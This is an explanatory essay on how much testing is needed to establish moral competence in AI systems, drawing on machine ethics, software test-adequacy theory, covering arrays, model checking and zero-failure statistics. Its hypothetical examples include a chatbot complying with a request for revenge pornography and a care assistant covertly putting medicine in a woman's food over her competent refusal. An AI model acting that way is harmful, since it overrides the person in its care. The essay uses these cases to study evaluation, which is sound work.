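# How much testing is enough to establish moral competence in an AI system

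## What is being claimed when an AI system is called morally competent

Researchers test the moral behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) systems much as they test other abilities. They describe a situation, record what the system answers or does, and compare the result with some standard. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such situations and a method of scoring the results. Most systems tested today are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. The wider field of machine ethics is older than these models and covers the design and study of any machine, including robots, whose decisions towards people have moral qualities.

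In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (2026), Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan surveyed the benchmarks for robots and language models and asked how much testing is enough to establish moral competence, or some degree of it. A score alone can't settle this. They think the answer depends partly on whether the machine carries out its own choice or a person uses the output to help make theirs. This difference affects which test cases are relevant and helps to identify how many are enough. They give no number and no method for finding one. Anyone who wants a number must first specify what the system is supposed to be competent to do.

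### Judging, comparing and choosing

To make a decision, a machine has to identify its options, evaluate each, compare them and pick one. Dennis and colleagues draw three abilities from this sequence: judging the moral qualities of an option, comparing several options by those qualities, and choosing the most ethical option by some standard. A benchmark could test any of these, and Dennis and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks rarely state which.

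Dennis and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose user supplies a photograph of a former partner and asks for pornography made from it. The chatbot makes a moral judgement when it retrieves, from its underlying language model, the information that creating revenge pornography is wrong. It makes a moral choice when it refuses, although it could have produced the material. Another chatbot could retrieve the same information and comply. A test that only checks whether a chatbot identifies such a request as wrong would give both full marks. Dennis and colleagues observe that benchmarks for language models have mostly measured judgements, so a high score does not show what the system does when somebody makes the request.

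Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), similarly distinguish the ability to understand moral concepts and reasons from the ability to shape one's behaviour by that understanding. They hold that current models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour and does not predict it. If they are right, more tests of judgement cannot make up for missing tests of choice. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models can write marking schemes for the analysis of moral cases that capture 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is respectable evidence that the models can identify the relevant considerations in a case, but it bears very little on what they would do.

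*Position* (2026), a paper on gaps in moral evaluation, divides the ability differently, separating competence with values from competence with norms. A model may give answers that fit human values, such as respect for a patient's wishes, and still misapply the rule about when a patient's refusal is decisive. No division is generally accepted, so anyone who claims that a model is morally competent has to specify which ability they mean.

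### Performance and competence

A second ambiguity concerns why the system's outputs are right. Haas and co-authors (*Nature*, 2026) base their account on the difference between moral performance and moral competence. One co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the terms to his university's news service, the UAB Reporter (2026). *Moral performance* is producing morally appropriate outputs, whatever the cause, while *moral competence* is the ability to produce them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the contrast is modeled on one in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from how the speaker uses it on a given occasion.

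A morally competent system answers correctly because it responds to *morally relevant features*, the facts about a situation that count for or against an option. In May's examples, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, though usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent system's answer therefore takes account of the party but not the day. A system that has merely absorbed many published discussions of lying may get the standard examples right but an unfamiliar one wrong, and testing it only on the standard examples would miss the problem.

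Competence matters in practice to someone deciding how much to test, because a test measures performance only on the cases it includes, while a claim of competence also covers situations that nobody tried. There is some reason to expect right answers in new situations if the system's earlier ones came from considerations that recur there, but little reason if they came from memory of similar examples and the new situations are unlike those examples. Haas and co-authors call competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", and they propose a programme of tests to detect it. May does not believe that current systems have it.

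A buyer may care only whether a machine behaves well, not why. If there are enough tests and they closely resemble the machine's daily work, a claim about its performance in that work may be all she needs. But that claim does not justify calling the machine "competent" in situations the tests left out.

The literature also uses the term in other senses. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which does not mention the reasons for acting. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) measure a form of it from behaviour alone, without a list of right answers. Among other things, they test whether a system's verdict stays the same when the wording changes and moves in one direction as the stakes rise. They present this as a minimum, and a consistently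 bad system could pass most of it. The phrase has a separate history in psychology. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test, which consists of two scenarios with twelve statements each. It scores how consistently a person deliberates, by reference to Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

Some definitions of moral competence are more demanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current language models do not have it. No number of test cases would change that. The definition based on Haas and co-authors requires less. A system can meet it without feeling anything, provided that the right considerations drive its outputs.

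### Who acts on the output

An *acting system* carries out its own choices, while an *advising system* gives its output to a person, who decides and acts. Dennis and colleagues call the corresponding competences decision-making and decision-aiding, and one of their examples shows why the two need different test cases. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to stay alive. Carla, also a diabetic, keeps insulin in her house, which Hal has no permission to enter. Whether Hal may break in is a good test case for an advising system, because Hal is the one who would act. It is a poor test case for a household robot, because the answer does not settle whether the robot itself may break in. Dennis and colleagues point out that an act that is right for a human can be wrong for a machine in the same position.

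The number of tests needed also depends on the person the system advises. An adviser's mistake does harm only if somebody follows the advice, and a careful person will catch some mistakes. Dennis and colleagues note that people who discuss systems with a human "in the loop" assume that no action takes place until that human has done her own moral reasoning. Much depends on this assumption, which seems weakest for the many systems that fall between acting and advising.

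Engineers have graded those intermediate systems for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. A recent scale for AI agents, meaning systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They sort agents by the role left to the user:

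- The operator directs all the work and calls on the agent for help.
- The collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its tasks.
- The consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- The approver comes in only when the agent meets an obstacle, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off.
- The observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

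The names of such levels can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is the "consultant" and the human asks the questions.

The approver role is awkward for testing because a person formally decides, but Feng and colleagues warn that a user who has lost interest may approve without thinking. They add that if two agents differ only by one simple approval, their risks are similar. The agent also has to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to submit for approval, and it carries out any that it fails to submit. It therefore seems best to classify individual outputs instead of whole products, counting an output as advice if a person really considers it and as an action otherwise.

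Even that classification can change while the software stays the same. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own programming agent. Experienced users moved from checking each action towards approving actions automatically, although they also interrupted more often when something looked unusual. The study covered only programming, and interrupting is also a form of oversight. Still, tests that were sufficient for an adviser when it was sold may be insufficient a year later if its user has turned it into something close to an acting system.

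### An assistant in the home

An invented example illustrates the difference. An AI assistant helps care for an older woman who lives at home, takes several medicines and sometimes refuses one. A similar system has existed as a prototype. In Scientific American, the machine-ethics researchers Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson described a robot that could choose whether and when to keep reminding a patient to take a medicine, or accept the patient's refusal. Robohub presented its readers with a related scenario, in which a robot has a duty to guarantee an elderly woman's safety and well-being, but she refuses.

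The acting version of the assistant deals with her directly. It decides whether to remind her again, let the matter rest or call the doctor, and also makes smaller choices, such as whether to mention the tablets in front of a visitor. It makes 200 morally relevant choices a day. The advising version only gives a human carer advice, 10 pieces a day, and the carer decides what to do.

In both versions, those who accept the assistant will tolerate one serious moral failure in 1,000 days. Examples would be hiding a tablet in her food after she has clearly and competently refused it, or keeping quiet when the missed dose puts her in danger. The advising version initially assumes that the carer follows the advice, so each piece of seriously wrong advice counts as a failure. A carer who caught some of it would reduce the number of failures. All of these figures are stipulated rather than measured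 in a real home.

### What "enough" needs before it means anything

Suppose the assistant's developer reports 500 results from tests about refused medicine, with no serious failures. Even with all 500 transcripts, nobody can tell whether that is enough until the developer has stated four things about the claim.

A developer who claims that an AI system is morally competent must state which ability the claim covers. Tests that ask for verdicts on what a nurse should do support a claim about judging, but they provide little evidence about the choices the system makes when it acts. The developer must also state whether the claim is about performance or competence. Letting a patient refuse a vitamin pill shows competence only if the assistant did so because she understood the decision and little was at stake. A test can probe this by changing those facts and checking whether the answer changes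 too.

Anyone making the claim also needs to state the *domain of use*, meaning the tasks, users and settings for which the system is cleared. The domain determines the *test space*, which is the set of all situations the claim covers. The tests are a sample of that space. A claim about one woman's medicines has a far smaller test space than a claim about the care of old people, let alone one about morality in general. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) criticizes existing evaluations because their ad hoc sets of cases are uninformative about general competence, as distinct from competence in a subdomain. A developer whose product has a narrow use may need to claim only competence in a subdomain, but she should not expect the result to hold in other domains. Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three simulated workplaces and found that success in one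 did not predict success in another.

A *case* is one distinct moral situation used as a test, and a *trial* is one run of the system on one version of a case. The number 500 is therefore ambiguous, since the developer may have tried 500 cases once each or five cases a hundred times each. Libert and colleagues ran 10,500 trials on every model, all on variants of just three scenarios. Some variants are *perturbations*, changes such as a paraphrase or an added detail that should not alter the moral answer. They test whether a good answer is stable but add no new moral situation. *Coverage* is how much of the test space the tests reach under a stated way of dividing it up, such as by how dangerous the missed dose is and how clearly the person understands her refusal. Five hundred cases in which a lucid woman refuses a pill she can safely miss would cover only a small part of that space.

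A claim of moral competence also needs a *tolerated failure rate*, the highest rate of moral failure that those who accept the system are willing to allow. Stating the rate requires a unit and a definition of failure, which is harder to give where people disagree about the right answer. A limit of one failure in 1,000 days is more demanding for the acting version of the assistant than for the other version, because the acting version has many more chances to fail each day and so each of its choices has to be safer.

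The last item is *confidence*, which is how sure those people want to be that the true failure rate is within the tolerated one. A system can pass every test by luck. At 95 per cent confidence, a system whose true failure rate exceeds the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. A family choosing an assistant and an authority licensing thousands of them might reasonably want different levels.

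All four assume that the system tested is the same as the one used in the home. Libert and colleagues treat the system being evaluated as the model together with its surrounding software, tools and settings. They found that changing one setting, which controls how random the model's output is, could move the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. Dennis and colleagues add that developers keep updating chatbots without changing their names, so a result may be obsolete by the time somebody relies on it. Feng and colleagues account for such changes in the certificates they propose, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. Each certificate would apply to one technical specification and one environment, and a change to either could invalidate it.

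A claim about a system's "degree of moral competence" then specifies all four items. For the acting assistant, the claim might be that in this woman's home, with these medicines, the system chooses acceptably because of the facts that make its choices acceptable, with at most one serious failure in 1,000 days, and that the tests support this at 95 per cent confidence. A claim could be weaker because it covers fewer situations, allows more failures, requires less confidence or is limited to good judgement. These weaknesses cannot be ranked on a single scale. An assistant with a low failure rate for one medicine is neither more nor less competent than one with a higher rate for the whole household, and a single score would hide this difference from the person choosing between them.

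## Theory: can the space of moral situations be bounded?

How much the developer of the home assistant can learn from a sample of tests depends on what a pass in one situation implies about the situations she left out. Software engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because ordinary programs also have far more possible inputs than anyone can try. They identified conditions under which a finite set of tests can prove a program correct. Moral situations would have to meet the same conditions before a finite set of tests could prove that a system always chooses acceptably.

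### When a finite set of tests proves correctness

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra claimed that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, responded with a theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors. Their approach divides the possible inputs into classes and establishes that if a program handles one member of a class correctly, it handles every member correctly. One test per class is then enough, however many inputs the class contains.

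Suppose a program charges half fare to bus passengers under 16. If someone can show from the code that it treats every age under 16 alike, one test with a nine-year-old is enough for all of them. The test alone can't show that the ages are treated alike, because the nine-year-old's fare would still be correct if a programmer had added a faulty rule for twelve-year-olds.

The theorem depends on two properties of a *test criterion*, a rule for what counts as a thorough set of tests. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines both. A criterion is *reliable* if a program that passes one set of tests meeting the criterion would pass every such set. It is *valid* if, for every error in the program, at least one such set reveals the error. Suppose a criterion has both properties and a program passes one set of tests that meets it. Because the criterion is reliable,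 the program would pass every other set that meets it. If the program contained an error, at least one of these sets would reveal it, because the criterion is valid. The program therefore contains no error.

Reliability alone is of little use. Suppose a program should square a number but doubles it instead, and the criterion allows only the inputs 0 and 2. Doubling and squaring give the same results for those inputs, so the program passes every time. An assistant that accepts every refusal would likewise pass any number of tests in which the woman refuses a vitamin pill.

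No computable criterion (one that a mechanical procedure could apply) has both properties for programs in general. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers recognised this within about a year and turned to practical approximations, such as running every statement in the program at least once. Testers can use such a criterion as a stopping rule or as a measurement. As a stopping rule, it takes a program *p*, a specification *s* and a set of tests *t*, and returns "adequate" or "inadequate". As a measurement, it returns a number from 0 to 1, and a tester can turn it into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold.

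The measurement, a number from 0 to 1, grades the tests and not the program, so a set of tests that reaches 90 per cent of the test space does not show that a system is 90 per cent morally competent. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, points out that knowing a program is correct does not establish that its testing was adequate. The definition also requires a specification, such as a fare table that gives the right fare for every passenger, and no such table exists for moral choices.

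Another way to get a finite set of tests is to limit the possible programs instead of dividing the inputs. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many inputs can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set of programs. The expected number of inputs is at most the logarithm of the set's size, or about 20 for a million programs if the logarithm is to base two. An examiner could use this result if she knew that a machine followed one of a million candidate principles and that the correct principle was among them. She has no comparable list for a language model. A model with seven billion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible forms. The bound then rises to 112 billion inputs, and nobody could say which form was correct.

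Dividing moral situations into classes would require a list of features complete enough that any two situations with the same features, to the same degree, call for the same choice.

### Coding a dilemma by its duties

The best-known short list comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed seven *prima facie* duties: keeping one's word, making up for wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not harming others. Each counts whenever it applies, and it becomes a person's actual duty unless a weightier one opposes it. Ross did not claim that his list was complete. If he was right, the considerations that can bear on a choice fall into a few kinds, but he gave no formula for weighing them, so the list does not determine the right choice when they conflict.

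Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who described the robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, tried to supply what Ross left to judgement. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that works out principles from cases in a dialogue with an ethicist. For each case, the ethicist identifies the relevant features, gives each a whole number for how far it is present or absent, and says which of two actions is preferable. The program infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. It represents an action only as a list of numbers showing how far the action satisfies or violates each duty.

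One of their dilemmas is whether an automatic control should take over from a driver. In one case the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing in the road ahead. The ethicist judges that the control should take over. Three duties apply:

| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a collision | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 |
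| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |

GenEth uses only the last column. It also stores the reverse of each case as an example of a wrong preference, here (0, −2, 2). It starts with a principle that every pair of actions satisfies, then raises the minimum differences until the principle excludes all the wrong preferences and still admits all the right ones. When no single set of minimums can do this, GenEth adds an alternative clause.

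In an earlier case, a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist preferred to leave the driver in control, and the difference was (0, 0, 2). GenEth derives a principle from the two cases. One action is preferable to another if it does better by at least 1 on staying in lane, or if it does worse by no more than 1 on staying in lane and by no more than 1 on autonomy.

This is the kind of division that Goodenough and Gerhart's approach needs. Anderson and Anderson hold that if two cases have the same features to the same degree, an action can't be right in one and the comparable action wrong in the other. If the ethicist's verdicts appear to break this rule and she stands by them, the cases must differ in a further feature or by a finer degree. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist adds the missing feature or distinction of degree.

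It is hard to know when the additions will end. The third driving case, about someone speeding to a hospital, added two duties, to keep within the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people. The fourth and fifth cases needed wider scales for three of the duties, from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. The number of possible lists of differences rose from 125, with three duties on the narrow scale, to 18,225, with five duties, three of them on the wider scale. The space of coded cases therefore grew nearly 150-fold while the ethicist entered six examples, all about a single decision.

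Six correct verdicts also don't guarantee that the next one will be correct. One of the final principle's five clauses makes an action preferable if it does better on staying in lane, and another if it does better on preventing imminent harm. If a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the automatic control would steer the car back towards the child, then having the system take control satisfies the first clause and leaving the driver in control satisfies the second. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. The six cases didn't expose this contradiction because the duties to stay in lane and to prevent harm never conflicted in them. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases doesn't cover everything an assisted-driving system might face, and they expect further cases to refine it.

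They also compared GenEth's verdicts with those of five ethicists on 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: reminding patients about medicine, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched GenEth's 123 times out of 140, or about 88 per cent, and a majority matched on every question. But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. Excluding that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also cases from which GenEth had derived its principles. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists accept the verdicts put into the program, but only the remaining 11 or so questions tested whether its principles extend to new cases.

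The most disputed question was whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept the patient's decision about treatment. Anderson and Anderson regard this as a sensitive area where an autonomous system is less likely to operate, and they argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. The acting assistant faces a version of this decision whenever the woman refuses a tablet, and it can't avoid the decision by keeping quiet, because that is also a choice. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about machines generally.

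### When a feature changes sides

GenEth can add as many features as an ethicist wants, but each feature always counts the same way, either for or against an action. Once GenEth has inferred a duty to maximise respect for autonomy, for example, more respect for autonomy always counts in an action's favour. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, by contrast, holds that a feature which counts for an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. He is the leading defender of *particularism*, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles.

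In one of Dancy's examples, I borrow a book from you and then learn that you stole it from the library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. Dancy thinks that in this case I have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a reason that the library's claim outweighs.

The same could be true of the woman's refusals. Her "no" is usually a reason to leave the tablet alone. But suppose she has an illness that sometimes makes her suspicious of her medicine. While well, she agreed with her doctor that suddenly refusing this tablet would be an early sign of relapse, and she asked the assistant to call him if it happened. Her "no" is now a reason to call him, which she would ordinarily resent. A developer who had tested the assistant on a hundred ordinary refusals would have learned little about how it would handle this one, even though "no" is the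 most prominent fact in all of them.

If particularism is true, nobody can be sure that a new situation belongs to a tested class just because it shares the features that mattered before. Tolmeijer and colleagues write that a particularist system would therefore need training on all possible cases, which is impossible, or would have to extrapolate without generalisations, which they consider highly challenging. They reviewed 49 papers on ethical machines and classed only two as purely particularist. This is poor evidence against particularism, since they also note that general rules are easier to program.

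Generalists, philosophers who believe in general principles, can reply that Dancy's example leaves out part of the reason. The full reason to return a book may be that I borrowed it from someone with a right to it. The stolen book does not meet that condition, so the full principle has no exception here. A principle about refusals could similarly include the condition that the person has not asked in advance for a different response.

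Particularists answer that such conditions may have no end. They also distinguish a reason from the circumstances that allow it to count. For example, your right to the book may enable my reason for returning it without being part of that reason. This distinction matters in moral philosophy but makes little difference to a tester, who has to include the woman's earlier request in the tests whether it is a hidden condition or a separate circumstance. The tester needs to know whether anyone can complete the list, and the generalist's reply does not show that anyone can.

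A compromise, which Dancy himself accepts in some form, is that certain features may be *default reasons*, which count in a particular direction unless something about the situation prevents it. A promise is a reason to act and a refusal is a reason to stop without further facts to make them so, and only the exceptions need explaining. This is more useful to a developer than the claim that anything might matter, because she can test ordinary refusals and then search for the circumstances that cancel or reverse them, starting with those that nurses and carers already know about. Passing a test with an ordinary refusal would give some evidence about other refusals, but no guarantee.

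Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made a further argument against particularism in 2000. They argued that people learn moral words from a finite number of examples and then apply them correctly to new cases, which would be impossible if the cases had no pattern in common. This seems right, and it gives some hope that a machine could acquire the ability too. But a person can recognise a pattern without being able to state it, as most people do with faces, and a tester who can't state the pattern can't use it to divide the test space into classes. She can still test the system on a sample of new cases, but some chance of error will remain.

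### Covering the combinations

Even if the developer has a complete list of features, she still has to deal with their combinations. If there are ten features with three levels each, such as the danger of missing the dose (none, moderate or serious) and how well the woman understands her refusal (fully, partly or not at all), there are 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, combinations. Writing that many cases would be expensive, and people would have to agree on an acceptable choice in each.

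Engineers reduce the number of cases with *covering arrays*. An array of strength two is a set of cases that includes every combination of levels for every pair of features. One case has serious danger and partial understanding, another has serious danger and full understanding, and so on for all 45 pairs. Each pair has nine combinations, which makes 405 to cover, and a single case covers 45 of them, so at least nine cases are necessary. Fifteen are certainly enough, and the smallest array in the published tables has fourteen.

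Fourteen cases can replace the full 59,049 for some kinds of failure but not others. If the assistant fails whenever the danger is serious, or whenever serious danger coincides with partial understanding, at least one of the fourteen cases will trigger the failure. If the failure also requires a visitor to be present, it may be that none of them will. Ten features form 120 groups of three, each with 27 combinations of levels, for a total of 3,240 combinations. Fourteen cases can contain at most 1,680 of these, or 52 per cent. For groups of four, the share is at most 17 per cent.

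The method therefore depends on how many features it takes to produce a failure. In 2004, D. Richard Kuhn and colleagues traced reported software failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Most failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. If moral failures were similar, a developer could cover every group of six features. That would take at least 729 cases, and in practice considerably more, but still a small fraction of the full 59,049.

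The finding may not carry over to moral tests. Kuhn and colleagues studied how faulty programs fail, but in a moral test the right answer itself can also depend on combinations of features. Even the small driving principle in GenEth has a clause that sets limits on four duties together. Anderson and Anderson report having proved earlier that adding up duties with fixed weights can't capture the relations between them. Particularism goes further and sets no limit on how many features may combine to change the force of a reason, so in the worst case a test would have to cover every combination.

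A language model may also fail because of something with no moral relevance, such as the order in which a description mentions the facts. An array built only from morally relevant features would not vary this order systematically. The developer can add order as an eleventh feature, but again only if she thinks of it.

Covering arrays are still worth using because they expose gaps that are easy to miss in a long list of similar cases. The 500 tests in which a lucid woman refuses a harmless pill, for example, would not even cover every pair. Pezzè and Young (2007) compare practical test criteria with building codes. A buyer may well avoid a house that doesn't meet the code, but wouldn't buy one just because it does. By the same reasoning, a developer could have good reason to reject a claim of moral competence if the tests missed any known pairs, but would still need to examine the claim further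 if they covered them all.

### Narrowing the domain of use

The developer could make the space smaller instead of trying to cover a huge one efficiently, for instance by clearing the assistant only to remind one woman about four medicines. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider machine ethics more manageable in a specific domain, although nearly three-quarters of the work they reviewed took a general approach. They also expect less disagreement about the right answer in everyday settings, as long as developers keep machines away from difficult dilemmas. For a narrow product, a panel of nurses, patients and relatives could plausibly list most of the features that matter.

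A narrow domain also makes it easier to estimate how often each situation occurs. Weyuker discussed the role of a program's intended environment in judging whether its tests are adequate. In a home where the woman refuses a tablet once a week and has visitors twice a day, a sensible set of tests will include many situations with visitors. It should also include some rare situations in which a mistake would be disastrous, even though these would rarely appear in a small random sample.

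But a developer can restrict a machine's tasks more easily than she can restrict what happens around it. Dennis and colleagues ask whether a household robot will leave its current task in an emergency, or stop a child from falling down the stairs. Neither event involves medicine, and both could happen while the assistant is discussing a tablet. Excluding such events would make the claim of competence easier to establish, but a family would probably still blame a machine that kept discussing the tablet when one occurred.

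It is also hard to know which features belong on the list, even for a narrow task. Dennis and colleagues observe that existing systems differ widely in the qualities they consider. Most concentrate on health and safety, and some add privacy or psychological well-being. GenEth also treats a robot's readiness for work, which affects how often it recharges, as an ethical matter. A team may therefore think its list is complete when it omits features that another team considers essential.

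The restriction works best when someone can enforce it. If the assistant can't open the front door, send money or change a prescription, the developer doesn't need to test how it would choose among those actions. Conversation has no comparable barrier. The woman can ask about her will or her loneliness at any time, and an assistant that talks freely will have to respond somehow. The advising version of the assistant is perhaps the easier of the two to confine, because a trained carer can learn which questions it is meant to answer and take the others elsewhere.

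### Checking every state

For some machines, engineers can replace sampling with proof. In *model checking*, a program examines every possible execution of a system, or of a simplified model of it, and reports whether any of them breaks a stated requirement. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster applied this to ethical choices in 2016. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes the design. One component makes the decisions using an ethical policy, which ranks abstract principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" in a fixed order. Other components report which principles each available action would breach, and the deciding component picks the least unethical action according to the ranking.

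A simplified version of the home example shows why this makes exhaustive checking possible. Suppose the acting assistant ranks three principles: do not endanger the woman, do not override a refusal that she understands, and do not reveal her condition to visitors. It compares two options at a time and receives a yes or no on whether each option would breach each principle. These six answers have 2^6, or 64, possible combinations. A model checker can go through all 64 and confirm that the assistant never breaches a higher-ranked principle when the other option would breach only lower-ranked ones. That result requires no confidence level, and it holds however many choices the assistant makes.

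This is a much stronger result than any number of passed tests, but it shows only that the assistant follows its policy. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that such proofs assume a correct specification, widely accepted in advance. If the policy contains nothing about humiliation, the proof also holds for an assistant that lectures the woman about her bowels in front of her granddaughter. The ranking may also be wrong. If danger always outranked refusal, the policy would justify hiding a tablet in her food to avert a slight risk, unless another principle forbade it, and a model checker would still confirm that the assistant had followed the policy.

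The reports can also be false. Suppose the woman turns her head away instead of speaking, and the component that detects refusals reports none. The assistant then makes the choice that would be right if she had not refused. Charisi and colleagues describe the difficulty of turning continuous sensor readings into definite propositions. Engineers must also give one clear meaning to general terms whose meaning depends on context. "Harm", for example, must be defined as something the machine can detect, and the 64 forms omit whatever that definition leaves out.

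Tests that describe a situation in words hide the same problem. Dennis and colleagues note that a philosophical dilemma comes with its options listed and its important features already selected. A machine in a home has to recognise for itself that it faces a choice between, say, protecting someone's privacy and alerting others to her distress. The moral test space for the acting assistant therefore includes perception. The advising version may depend on the carer's description, which can also be mistaken, but a carer in the room may notice that the advice does not fit what she sees.

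Such proofs suit machines that choose by explicit rules. According to Charisi and colleagues, they work best in limited domains where designers can predict the context of each decision. Systems that learn from data, which now include the language models behind most assistants, are much harder to certify because their builders often can't tell why a system reached a particular solution. Charisi and colleagues suggest coverage-driven testing for complicated systems in real surroundings. This method generates many varied situations, partly at random, and adjusts later tests based on earlier ones. They accept that it is less exhaustive than proof.

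They also suggest a combination in which a system first learns to recognise the ethical implications of its actions, and then applies a fixed policy to them. In the home, a learned component would judge whether the woman has refused, whether she understands the risk and whether a visitor can overhear. Explicit rules would then decide what the system does. The developer could prove that the rules always follow the policy, and test only the learned component. The developer would still have to test that component on a sample of the ways a person can refuse a tablet, and the proof about the rules would not reduce the size of the sample needed.

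## Statistics: how many cases support a claimed failure rate

Developers can prove claims about a system's explicit rules, but for a language model, or the learned part of a mixed system, they have to test a sample of cases, count the failures and calculate how high the true failure rate could still be. If the system passes every case, the calculation is short and gives the minimum number of cases needed to support a claimed failure rate.

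### A run with no failures

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of the situations it meets in use, and a developer draws *n* cases at random from those situations. The system passes each case with probability 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95 per cent confidence, the developer rules out every failure rate that would have produced a clean run less than one time in twenty. The highest rate left is the solution of

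(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

or *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the highest remaining rate is about 3/*n*. A clean run of 500 cases therefore leaves open any failure rate up to 0.6 per cent.

If the system fails once, the developer has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the left-hand side, and the highest remaining rate rises to about 4.7/*n*. The number of cases needed for a given claim rises with each failure:

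| Highest failure rate claimed | Cases with no failure | Cases with one failure | Cases with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

A developer who runs 299 cases and sees one failure can claim only that the failure rate is at most 1.58 per cent. The limit for the acting version of the home assistant is one failure in 200,000 choices, so showing that it meets this limit would take about 600,000 cases even if it failed none of them.

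These figures apply to a single kind of failure, or to all kinds counted together. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which also gives the figure of 2,995, considers systems that must meet a separate limit for each of several critical errors. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets all the limits, evaluators must divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of a mistaken claim among them. With five kinds of moral failure and a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each, each kind gets 1 per cent, and the minimum rises to 4,603 cases.

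If a test gives 95 per cent confidence, a system over the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that a system that passes is within the limit, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which 90 are just over the limit and 10 are nearly perfect. About four or five of the 90 will pass by luck, along with the 10 good ones, so nearly a third of the systems that pass will be over the limit.

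In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this arithmetic to safety benchmarks for language models. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to support a claimed failure rate of at most 1 per cent, because a run with no failures rules out rates above 0.57 per cent. Kaur audited eight sets of tests and judged them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

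Passing every test case is also weak evidence of improvement when failures are rare. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a system's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. If the claim is true, the new system would pass all of 520 test cases 77 per cent of the time, but the old one would still do so 59 per cent of the time.

### Rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this requirement as reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

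Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated the testing time for such a system in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

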